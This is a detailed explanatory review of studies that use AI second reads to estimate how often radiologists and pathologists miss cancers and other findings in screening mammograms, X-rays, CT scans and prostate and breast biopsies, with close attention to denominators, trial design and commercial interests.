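### What 39 months of follow-up adds

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. Most of the mammograms dated from 2015 and 2016, so the researchers could count every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of screening. They counted 2,001, of which 876 were found at the original screen, 336 between screens (interval cancers) and 789 at the next screen.

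The AI flagged 9.33 of these cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. The AI caught 54% of all 2,001 cancers and the reader caught 44%. Both shares are low because the total includes many cancers that were not visible at the original screen. The AI also proposed recalling more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. Before any arbitration, it would have found about 200 more cancers than the first reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms.

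The AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of those found at the next screen, but missed about 9% of the cancers that routine screening had found at the time. The AI and the humans therefore make partly different errors, which is why combining them helps. When the researchers replaced the second human reader with the AI, the combination found 231 cancers that two humans had missed and lost 40 that two humans had found, 35 of them invasive or high-grade. These counts are from before arbitration. In a companion experiment by Warren and colleagues, most of the gain disappeared because arbitrators overruled many of the AI's correct recalls.

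Human readers had more trouble reading the mammograms of women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for comparison. The first reader flagged 11.8% of these women for recall and the AI flagged 7.1%, but the AI found at least as many cancers.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI at 12 London sites during the winter of 2023–24, without showing its output to the readers. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AI's threshold had been set using mammograms from about eight years earlier, and newer X-ray machines probably contributed to the high recall rates. After the researchers made the threshold stricter, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

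### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. This tested more directly whether AI-supported screening leaves women better off, which a count of missed cancers does not show. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also helped them detect cancers. Because the radiologists had this help, the trial can compare the two systems but cannot count individual readers' errors.

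Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
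| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening classified as normal.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this does not prove that AI reduced it. The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to standard reading or better. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI passed. But the interval is also compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers, no change, or 18% more. There were about 82 interval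 cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and its interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, its sensitivity would still have been:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%

So about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared without any fall in interval cancers.

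The trial also gives an independent estimate of the share of cancers that double reading misses. Standard double reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 and AI-supported reading found 6.4, so double reading missed roughly a fifth of the cancers that AI-supported reading could find. The uncertainty range is about 8% to 34%, which includes the 9.4% from GEMINI.

England began a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of that size could show whether interval cancers fall, if the researchers follow the women for long enough.

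### Could the reader have seen it?

The English programme reviews old mammograms to decide whether an interval cancer was missed because of a reading error. At least two reviewers examine the earlier mammogram independently, before seeing the images taken at diagnosis. They then compare the two sets of images to check that any suspicious spot matches the tumour. They call the original reading unsatisfactory only if the cancer was obvious and every reviewer would have recalled the woman. If they disagree, they classify the reading as satisfactory with learning points.

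By this standard, few interval cancers are errors. *Breast screening* estimates that 80% were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and most readers would have caught the remaining 7%. The standard favours the original reader, because one dissenting reviewer is enough to clear them, but hindsight works against the reader, because every reviewer knows that the woman developed cancer.

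Other reviews have reached very different figures. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, a British study of 476 interval cancers, found that 59% were visible in hindsight, but reviewers rated only 5% as suspicious and another 25% as showing minimal signs. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) classed 31% of 119 Swiss interval cancers as potentially missed. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, another British study, put the figure at 12.9%. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* reports that screening units differ in how they classify these cases even within England.

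These choices have a large effect on the miss rate. The following table takes the English averages of nine cancers found and three interval cancers per 1,000 women, and applies four definitions of a miss:

| What counts as a miss | Misses per 1,000 women | Misses as a share of cancers found or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 3.0 | 25% |
| Any sign visible in hindsight (59%, from the review of 476) | 1.8 | 16% |
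| Any sign visible in hindsight (20%, English programme) | 0.6 | 6% |
| Most readers would have caught it (7%) | 0.2 | 2% |

A critic of radiologists could quote 25% and a defender could quote 2% from the same mammograms. The bottom row is the fairest of the four for judging readers, though its figure is probably somewhat low because of the unanimity rule. All four rows omit cancers that were visible at one screen but not found until the next. Kelly and colleagues counted more than twice as many cancers at the next screen as interval cancers, and nobody knows how many of those next-screen cancers a good reader should have caught earlier.

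An AI flag does not prove that a cancer was visible, because the AI can flag the right woman but mark the wrong spot. The Google AI marked the exact lesion in 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, or about 15% of all interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used a layered form of mammography, an AI marked the right place in 35% of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 24%. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2021 Swedish study in which an AI gave its highest risk score to 143 of 429 interval cancers. Reviewers could see at least minimal signs in 96 of those, and the AI had marked the correct location in 83. That is 19% of the interval cancers, compared with the third that the AI had scored as high-risk.

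An AI can also identify women at high risk whose mammograms show nothing for a reader to report. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial published in December 2026, studied women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. If MRI finds a tumour that left no sign on the mammogram, the reader made no error, because the tumour was beyond the limits of mammography.

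### Would the cancer have mattered?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to treatment she did not need. Overdiagnosis also makes it harder to count readers' errors, because a biopsy can prove that a reader missed a cancer without showing that the miss would have done harm.

The German results give some reason for concern. Nine of the ten cancers found only by AI were invasive, and all nine belonged to a subtype that usually grows slowly. Four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. In GEMINI, seven of the 11 extra cancers were invasive, six of them intermediate-grade and one high-grade. The other four had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Such cancers do not always progress, but three of these four were high-grade. There were too few cancers to estimate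 how common overdiagnosis was.

MASAI provides a better test because it has a control group. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If the AI had only found cancers that were about to cause symptoms, the two numbers should have been closer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after the two-year follow-up or not at all, although the interval cancer rates are imprecise and the benefit could be larger.

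*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes a more favourable view. It considers the extra cancers in MASAI a sign of genuine benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection of dangerous cancers would produce this pattern, but many overdiagnosed cancers would also fit the description. The interval cancers are more encouraging evidence. The AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer outside the slow-growing subtype (43 against 59), though the researchers present these only as descriptive comparisons. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these possibilities, because if the AI is finding dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up afterwards in the AI group than in the control group.

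Overdiagnosis is much less of a problem for interval cancers, because most are found through symptoms. The strongest evidence of harmful misses is therefore the 83 Swedish interval cancers that the AI had correctly located and reviewers could see in hindsight. But the cancers counted as visible include some with only minimal signs, which many careful readers would have passed as normal.

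## What has AI checking found in routine X-ray and CT reports?

Outside screening programmes, hospitals seldom learn what happened to patients whose scans they reported as normal. Some hospitals and companies now run AI on X-rays and CT scans after the radiologist has signed the report. Studies that compared AI results with these reports have confirmed missed findings in 0.02% to 1.4% of scans. The share of abnormalities that radiologists missed is much higher, reaching 28% for brain aneurysms in one study.

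As in the heart-scan study by Brin and colleagues, one program reads the image, another reads the report, and reviewers examine any mismatch. Because the check happens after the report is written, it cannot influence the original reading or interrupt the radiologist with false alarms.

Hospitals often use the same comparison to monitor the AI rather than the radiologist, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. If a hospital treats the signed report as the right answer, then when the AI correctly flags something the radiologist missed, the hospital will count it as a false alarm.

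### A test at two Dutch hospitals

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial version of this check on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The software flagged 5,289 of them (21.1%). A radiologist who worked for the software company reviewed the flagged cases and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant miss, meaning one that could change the patient's treatment and lead to harm. One radiologist at each hospital then reviewed its cases, and the two accepted 35 of the 47.

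Of the 35 misses, 25 were nodules or masses, about half of them under a centimetre across. Six were small pneumothoraces (air trapped around the lung) and four were consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material). The radiologist reported one ovarian cancer patient's X-ray as normal, but it showed a nodule that turned out to be a metastasis.

Nearly all the other flags were false alarms or unimportant. Some arose because the reporting radiologist had written something like "known extensive disease" instead of listing every finding. The company's radiologist could dismiss most flags at a glance and spent about three seconds on each case.

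The hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of the 47. In seven cases they were not convinced that the finding was there, and in two they considered it unimportant. In the other three, earlier scans showed the same thing unchanged, but the company's radiologist had no access to those scans. Only these three rejections clearly corrected a mistake, and the other nine were differences of opinion. Either side could have been biased, since one reviewer worked for the company selling the check and the others were judging their own departments. Data on what happened to the patients might have settled some of these cases, but the researchers had none.

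The 5,242 cases that the company's radiologist dismissed are a bigger source of uncertainty. The hospitals' radiologists did not review them, so the second review could only lower the count of misses. If 1% of those three-second dismissals were wrong, the count would rise by 52, from 35 to 87.

### Why the rate is so low

The 35 confirmed misses are 0.14% of all the X-rays, while the classic studies by Garland and others put the miss rate at around 30%. Topff and colleagues also cite a study by Plesner and colleagues that used the same AI algorithm and found that radiologists' reports missed 27.7% of abnormal chest X-rays.

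Part of the explanation is again the denominator. The Dutch radiologists' reports mentioned a nodule or mass in 1,224 cases, and the check added 25:

25 ÷ (1,224 + 25) = 2.0%

This is 20 times the rate for nodules across all X-rays, but far below 30%. Many of the reported nodules were probably easy to see or already known, especially at the cancer centre. The reviewers also counted only misses that could affect the patient's outcome. Two other studies, which looked only at X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, found relevant misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of them. Topff and colleagues attribute their lower figure to their wider range of X-rays and stricter definition.

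The check is also limited to seven kinds of finding, and it cannot detect the error when a radiologist describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless.

The rate at which radiologists miss brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, depends heavily on whether it is calculated across all scans or only those with an aneurysm. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that radiologists at Northwell Health, an American health system, read 3,856 CT scans without seeing the AI's results. They agreed with the AI on more than 96% of the scans, but the AI correctly identified 55 aneurysm cases that they had not reported.

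The published percentages imply that the radiologists found 140 aneurysm cases and the AI found 165, including 110 that both found. Of the 195 known cases, the radiologists missed 55 (28%) and the AI missed 30 (15%). The AI also raised about 46 false alarms, and the radiologists about 11. The capture–recapture formula suggests that both missed another 15 cases, which is probably an underestimate. Many small aneurysms never burst, so not all of these misses would have led to harm.

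The same pattern appears in the heart scans that Brin and colleagues checked for lung clots and the head scans that Järlevi and colleagues checked for bleeding:

| Study and finding | Misses as a share of all scans | Misses as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues, lung nodules or masses | 0.1% | 2% |
| Järlevi and colleagues, bleeding in the head (first reader) | 0.6% | 14% |
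| Brin and colleagues, lung clots on heart scans | 0.7% | 45% |
| Imaging Technology News, brain aneurysms | 1.4% | 28% |

### Narrower checks on emergency scans

The software in the Dutch study flagged one X-ray in five, which is too many for most hospitals to review without outside help. A check can flag far fewer cases if it is limited to a few dangerous conditions and to findings the AI is confident about.

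*Cross-Check QA*, an American study of 111,674 urgent CT scans, used AI to look for bleeding in the head, neck fractures and clots in the lungs. The AI marked 12,412 scans as positive, but the workflow flagged only the 46 with a negative report and an unopened AI result. An automatic email alerted the hospital's quality team, who confirmed 26 missed diagnoses. In 85% of cases, staff corrected the report and informed the patient's doctors within 24 hours of the original signature. In an emergency, this speed is an advantage over an audit done months later.

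Cavallo and colleagues ran another narrow check, for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm, on 19,246 emergency CT scans. Topff and colleagues report that it flagged only 50 scans and that 34 of these led to a correction.

In a more recent deployment, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI called LiON as an extra reader to look for liver tumours in 10,333 patients in routine care in China (*Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*). When the AI disagreed with the first report, a senior radiologist reviewed the case and could refer it to a panel, according to the trial's registration on Syfrah. This process found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant, and led to 37 amended reports.

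Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) says the malignant lesions were about a centimetre across on average and looked much like the surrounding tissue. It adds that a known cancer elsewhere in the body can draw a doctor's attention away from the liver. It also says the discoveries changed these patients' treatment plans, which seems to mean all 15. Caixin's *解药｜如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* (2026) says treatment changed immediately for four patients, and Zhang and colleagues mention changes only for "a subset of patients".

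The trial had no control group, so it cannot show whether patients did better because of the AI. One of the hospitals involved has registered a randomised trial that will compare how often malignant tumours are missed with and without AI assistance. That trial has not started recruiting, according to Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*.

### Checks by language models

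Language models can now check reports without hand-written rules. The largest recent evaluation, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave them only the text. It drew on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, each drafted by a junior radiologist and reviewed by a senior one. Two experienced radiologists still found errors within the text of 4.6% of them, such as "left" for "right", or a clear fracture in the description and no fracture in the conclusion. The language model Qwen3 caught 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained an error.

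A program that checks only the report's text cannot find a tumour that the report never mentions. Many of these errors are also writing mistakes, which reveal little about the radiologist's judgement of the image.

Other models receive both the image and the report. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a study in which such models were better than text-only ones at finding errors that researchers had planted in chest X-ray reports. But planted errors can be too easy to spot. In an early version of their test, Cheng and colleagues found that a model scored well from the report alone, so its score did not show that it had compared the report with any evidence from the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) raises the same problem for models that receive the X-ray itself. To find out whether such a checker works, a hospital should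 therefore test it on findings that were missed in real reports.

Results also depend on the model and the kind of error. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) got poor results from two older models that were given no examples of the task (*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*).

### A teleradiology company's figures

vRad, an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, runs its own AI check on signed reports. Its chief medical officer wrote in Radiology Business that the check and the company's quality committee catch about 40 missed lung clots and two missed aortic dissections (tears in the body's main artery) each month. The company reads about 500,000 scans a month, but we can't turn these numbers into miss rates without knowing how many of the patients had each condition.

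The article says that vRad's radiologists miss 1% of aortic dissections and 49% of fluid collections around the spinal cord. The company calculated these rates by adding up misses found through the AI, human quality checks and malpractice claims.

vRad has a commercial interest in these claims. It wants to offer its AI models to clients, and the article invites radiologists to contact its recruiters. A high miss rate makes the AI look more useful, although 49% also reflects poorly on the company's own doctors. Radiologists plausibly do miss a rare and subtle condition often, but the exact figure needs independent confirmation.

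### Comparison with ordinary peer review

Radiologists were checking one another's reports long before AI could. The most common system in North America is RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology. When a radiologist compares a new scan with an older one, she can also score the older report. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes the scale, which runs from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means she agrees with the report, and the other scores mean it contains an error in diagnosis. She gives a 2 if radiologists would not usually make the correct diagnosis, a 3 if they usually should, and a 4 if they almost always should.

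This skews which cases get reviewed, because patients who never have another scan never enter the system and busy radiologists can skip reviews. O'Keeffe and colleagues think radiologists probably skip the most complex cases. In their Canadian pilot, software chose 2,241 cases at random to prevent this skew, but the reviewers still left 24% undone. One reviewer completed only 26% of their assigned cases.

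The reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the reports they scored and found clinically significant discrepancies in 0.6%. Earlier studies using the same scale found rates of 0.2% to 3.0%. These rates are surprisingly low, since the reviewer also has a newer scan, which should make it easier to see what the first radiologist missed.

One likely reason is that colleagues score leniently. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study that compared scores with written comments and found that some reports marked as agreement had received criticisms that deserved a score of 2. They also cite one institution where some radiologists gave no 2s while another gave them in 7.3% of reviews. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) notes that earlier studies found poor agreement between physicians who evaluated their peers. In *Transitioning to Peer Learning*, Lee, Cohen and colleagues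 report that their department's scored system produced only five significant discrepancies in a year.

Blinded review seems to find more discrepancies. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study by the AI company Aidoc in which outside specialists scored more than 20,000 cases on a version of the RADPEER scale, without knowing which radiologists had used Aidoc's software to draft the report. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 4.8% of chest X-rays and 4.4% of CT scans reported without the software, and in 3.3% and 2.4% of those reported with it. The Canadian reviewers had found them in only 0.7% of X-rays.

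The sevenfold difference on X-rays is large and fits the other evidence that colleagues under-report, though Aidoc sells the product and its cases may have been harder than those of the Canadian outpatient clinics. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* describes a full re-reading of 993 urgent scans, which found discrepancies that would alter treatment in 5.6%. A higher rate is expected there because the original readers were trainees.

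AI can also select reports for review. Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?* describes a project in which AI flagged 136 CT scans with a possible unreported lesion, and radiologists confirmed 13 misses. The researchers estimated that without AI they would have needed to review at least 66 scans to find each miss.

| Method | Cases a person reviewed | Confirmed misses or significant discrepancies | Reviews for each one |
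|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peer review (O’Keeffe and colleagues) | 1,705 | 10 | about 170 |
| Broad AI check of X-rays (Topff and colleagues) | 5,289 | 35 | about 150 |
| AI-selected CT review (Health Imaging) | 136 | 13 | about 10 |
| Narrow AI check of urgent CT (*Cross-Check QA*) | 46 | 26 | about 2 |

By this measure, the broad AI check was barely better than random peer review, but the comparison is unfair because it ignores review time and how serious the misses were. Each review in the AI check took three seconds, so finding each confirmed miss took the external radiologist less than nine minutes. The misses it found were also more serious than the Canadian discrepancies, which included an old healed spinal injury and an unchanged bone lesion.

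Many radiology departments are replacing scores with peer learning, in which colleagues discuss mistakes without grading one another, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. In Britain, 97% of hospitals hold peer learning meetings, according to a radiologist quoted in RSNA's *peer learning across the globe*. But RAD Magazine's *With nine out of 10 skipping peer review* reports that about 90% of NHS imaging departments do no formal peer review, and that almost all of those blame a lack of time. These figures come from a Royal College of Radiologists audit, as reported by a company that sells peer-review software.

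Radiologists may well be more willing to admit mistakes if their department discusses them without giving scores. But a department that discusses only the mistakes people bring to a meeting cannot work out how often its radiologists are wrong.

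## What has AI checking found in pathology?

Biopsies are often used to check whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, but a biopsy result is also an expert's judgement, because a pathologist decides whether the tissue contains cancer. Some laboratories now use AI to check these decisions, mostly for prostate biopsies. One laboratory in Puerto Rico changed 3.1% of its pathologists' initial benign diagnoses. In a British study, nearly all the changes were to a cancer's grade, on which pathologists often disagree.

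### How a second read works

In a prostate biopsy, a doctor uses a needle to take a dozen or more thin cores of tissue. The laboratory slices and stains them, and a pathologist examines the slices under a microscope or on a screen. A cancer may occupy only a tiny part of one core. If the pathologist finds cancer, she grades how abnormal it looks, usually with a Gleason score from 6 to 10, which also places it in a grade group from 1 to 5. Some spots look suspicious but not clearly cancerous, and pathologists call these atypical small acinar proliferation, or ASAP.

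A pathologist who is unsure can order special stains. Normal prostate glands have an outer layer of cells that takes up certain stains, and cancerous glands lack this layer. A stain can therefore confirm a missed cancer with evidence the first pathologist didn't have.

The US regulator, the FDA (2025), describes a typical second read in its clearance summary for the program Ibex Prostate Detect. The software analyses scanned slides from cases that a pathologist has called benign and flags any slide likely to contain cancer. A pathologist then looks at the slide again, with a heat map over the suspicious area, and changes the diagnosis, rejects the flag or orders more tests. Like most second readers, the software doesn't look for cancer diagnoses that the pathologist got wrong.

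When an AI flags a single slide, it may not mean that a pathologist missed a diagnosis. In a test at Pittsburgh, an AI flagged six slides on which expert pathologists had noted nothing. Dhir, one of the researchers, told Imaging Technology News that the pathologist might already have seen enough cancer in the patient's other samples to recommend treatment.

### The first deployment, in Israel

Maccabi Healthcare Services, a large Israeli health provider, already had a second pathologist review every prostate cancer diagnosis, but only one pathologist signed each benign diagnosis. About 60% of diagnoses were benign. Ibex first tested its software on 136 old biopsies that pathologists had called benign, 80 from Maccabi and the rest from two other institutes. The software found missed cancers in four of them (2.9%).

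Two of the four were at Maccabi, and in both cases special stains confirmed a small, low-grade cancer. Within two years of the biopsy, both men had been diagnosed with higher-grade cancer and had their prostates removed. The stains are good evidence that the original diagnoses were wrong. The later disease is weaker evidence that the errors did harm, because a prostate can contain several separate tumours and the higher-grade cancer may not have come from the one in the biopsy.

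In March 2018 Maccabi began running the software on all new prostate biopsies, and one alert led to a benign diagnosis being corrected to low-grade cancer. Pantanowitz and colleagues published results from routine use in 2020. CAP Today's summary, *An AI algorithm for prostate cancer diagnosis in whole slide images* (2021), reports that the software checked 11,429 slides from 941 cases and raised 560 cancer alerts and 90 alerts about a higher grade. Pathologists ordered extra cuts or stains after 51 of the cancer alerts, and asked for a third opinion on two of those. We can't calculate an error rate from these figures, because an order for extra cuts or stains shows only that the alert raised a doubt, and the summary doesn't give the number of diagnoses that changed.

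Maccabi added a similar check for breast biopsies in December 2019. Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022) report on 5,954 cases in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, but they also don't give the total number of corrections. Three-quarters of the alerts required no change, and the rest led to extra sections or stains. The paper describes four amended reports. In one, a 30-year-old woman's diagnosis changed from a cancer confined to the milk ducts, with suspected tiny invasion, to an invasive cancer. Stains confirmed the invasion, and further tests on the invasive cancer affected her choice of treatment.

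### Three years in Puerto Rico

Santa-Rosario, Gustafson and colleagues (2024) give a much fuller count in *Validation and three years of clinical experience in using an artificial intelligence*. Their laboratory, CorePlus, ran the Ibex software on 9,267 prostate cases between June 2020 and May 2023. A pathologist diagnosed each case first, the software then analyzed every slide, and the pathologist dealt with any alert before signing the report.

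The pathologists first called 4,385 of the cases benign, and the software raised a cancer alert in 1,733 of these (39.5%). It had flagged 5.7% of the slides, but a case has about 13 slides and one flag is enough to raise an alert. After looking again, the pathologists changed 136 diagnoses. (The paper's text gives 128, but its yearly counts add up to 136.) They dismissed about 12 alerts for each one that led them to change a diagnosis. The software also suggested a higher grade for 380 cases that pathologists had placed in the lowest category, and they changed 24 of those.

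The paper summarises these results with a measure called "AI Impact", which is the share of all cases in which an alert led to a changed diagnosis:

(136 + 24) ÷ 9,267 = 1.7%

The paper reports 1.8%, apparently because it added two percentages that it had already rounded. The denominator includes thousands of cancers that the pathologists had found unaided. The 136 changed benign diagnoses look different when compared with other totals:

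| 136 changed benign diagnoses as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 136 ÷ 9,267 | 1.5% |
| Cases first called benign | 136 ÷ 4,385 | 3.1% |
| All cases eventually called cancer or suspicious | 136 ÷ (4,882 + 136) | 2.7% |
| Benign cases with a cancer alert | 136 ÷ 1,733 | 7.8% |

The third row is closest to a miss rate, but it depends on who judged the alerts, usually the pathologist who had made the original diagnosis, with an occasional consultation. She may have defended her first reading or deferred too easily to the software, and no independent panel checked her decision. Two of the paper's authors own equity in Ibex.

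AI Impact ranged from 0.75% for one pathologist to 3.5% for another. Santa-Rosario and colleagues take this as a sign that performance varies, which is plausible, but some pathologists may have had harder cases or been more willing to change their minds. The number of changed benign diagnoses fell from 56 in the first year to 33 in the third. The pathologists may have learned from the alerts or become quicker to dismiss them.

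In a test on 101 earlier cases, the software itself missed nine of 230 slides with cancer, although it flagged at least one other slide from each of those patients.

### The 13% figure

When the FDA cleared Ibex Prostate Detect in early 2025, Ibex Medical Analytics announced that its own unpublished studies had found a 13% rate of missed cancers among consecutive patients with an initial benign diagnosis. This is about four times the Puerto Rican figure for benign diagnoses.

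The 13% figure seems to come from a study described in the FDA summary, though the summary doesn't include the figure. Ibex collected 347 old cases from two American sites and one elsewhere, all of which pathologists had first called benign. Two independent experts judged the slides, and a third decided when they disagreed. If 13% of the 347 cases were positive, that would be about 45 patients.

The 13% is therefore the share of benign diagnoses that were wrong, not the share of cancers that pathologists miss. Suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 biopsies and calls 500 benign. If 13% of those are wrong, it has missed 65 of 565 positive cases, or 11.5%. If it had called 800 benign with the same 13% wrong, it would have missed 104 of 304 positive cases, or 34%.

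The experts also counted ASAP as positive, so some of the "missed cancers" may have been suspicious spots rather than definite cancer. This and the use of independent judges could each explain part of the gap with Puerto Rico. Three sites are too few to represent pathologists in general.

News reports changed the meaning of the figure. Clarke (2025) wrote in Urology Times that pathologists had missed 13% of the cancers that the AI identified, which uses a different denominator. Targeted Oncology (2025) reported that the AI had identified 13% of the cancers that pathologists missed, which would make it a very poor check on their work. The AI flagged 80.8% of the positive cases, but it also flagged more than half of the cases that the experts agreed were benign.

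In the second study in the FDA summary, twelve pathologists read a set of slides, about half of them positive, first without the software and then with it as a second reader. In the second-read arm, they initially called 113 positive slides benign and corrected 41 of these after seeing the software's flags. They also changed 36 correct benign readings into false alarms. One pathologist corrected eight of nine misses but wrongly changed 11 of 86 benign readings. Two others corrected none of their misses and made one new false alarm between them.

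### What happened in British hospitals

The most informative recent deployment is Articulate Pro, a study at three specialist hospitals in England. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes a phase at two of the hospitals in which pathologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing the output of the AI Paige Prostate. Another pathologist, who knew what the first had concluded, helped settle important disagreements.

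The check changed 21 of 386 diagnoses (5.4%), and local review boards judged that five of the changes (1.3% of all diagnoses) could have affected the patient's care. Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade. The other two were benign diagnoses, one changed to low-grade cancer and the other to ASAP.

The pathologist had seen the tiny spot of low-grade cancer, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain to make sure. The pathologist then recorded a benign diagnosis, knowing that the AI would look next and expecting it to flag the spot. A simple count of disagreements would treat this as a cancer that the human missed and the AI caught. A confidence rating beside the first diagnosis would have shown the pathologist's doubt.

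In this phase, the AI failed to flag 11 cases that were positive in the final reports, of which nine were ASAP and two were cancer. It correctly cleared only 59% of benign cases at one hospital and 77% at the other, though there were few benign cases. Paige, which makes the software, helped to design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

The third hospital abandoned the same procedure after 11 cases because recording and settling every disagreement took too long. All three hospitals then switched to showing pathologists the AI's output while they read the slides. This reduced the number of cases needing special stains and, at one hospital, shortened the average wait for a report by 30 hours. CorePlus has also introduced AI at the first reading. Fewer stains and shorter waits are good reasons to use AI this way, but it leaves no independent first opinion from the pathologist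 to check.

AI checking can also introduce new errors. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists each reviewed 115 cases with AI help and together missed the diagnosis 35 times. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those reviews. These 19 errors came from six cases, and in four of those cases pathologists had recognised the cancer when they worked without the AI.

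### Missed cancers and disputed grades

Pathologists agree much more about whether a prostate biopsy contains cancer than about the cancer's grade. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Gleason Grading* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2020) compared general pathologists with specialists in prostate and urinary disease. The generalists matched the specialists on the presence of a tumour in 94.7% of cases but on its grade in only 58.0%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence & Tissue Biomarkers*. An AI matched the specialists on presence in 94.3% of cases and on grade in 71.7%.

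Specialists also disagree with one another about grades. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and grading of prostate cancer in biopsies* (2020) reports average kappa scores of 0.60 to 0.73 between individual experts and their peers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI scored 0.62, so it agreed with the experts about as well as some of them agreed with their peers.

In Articulate Pro, the pathologists had an agreement score of 0.63 with one another in a grading exercise before the deployment. The AI and the reporting pathologist later gave different grades to 114 of 281 cancers, but the check changed only 19 grades. It makes little sense to count the 114 disagreements as errors by the pathologists. Even the 19 changes show only that two pathologists preferred another grade after seeing the AI's answer.

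The grade still matters because it helps decide whether a man has treatment or regular monitoring. If a surgeon later removes the prostate, a pathologist can examine far more of the tumour and grade it again. This second grade is a better standard than another opinion on the same slides, but it is still an opinion, and the biopsy needle may have sampled a milder part of the tumour. It is also available only for men who have surgery, who are not typical of all men with prostate cancer.

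Breast biopsies raise the same problem at the border between benign and malignant. Sandbank and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists agreed on about 75% of diagnoses overall but on as few as 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that fall short of cancer. In their own validation test, which included many difficult cases, the pathologists disagreed on 58 of 436 cases. They resolved six of these disagreements, all between benign tissue and atypia or early cancer, only after meeting at a shared microscope. Two of the four corrections described from routine use were changes from benign to atypia, which are weaker evidence of error than the invasive cancer that stains confirmed.

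### Signs of cancer in benign tissue

An AI may predict future cancer from tissue that contains none, as it can from a clear mammogram. Clarke (2025), in *AI tool can detect prostate cancer missed by pathologists*, describes a study of 213 Swedish men whose first biopsies pathologists had called benign. Within 30 months, 88 of them developed clinically significant prostate cancer, while 125 remained free of detected cancer for eight years. The AI flagged the original biopsies of 92% of the men who developed cancer, and wrongly flagged those of 32% of the men who remained free of it.

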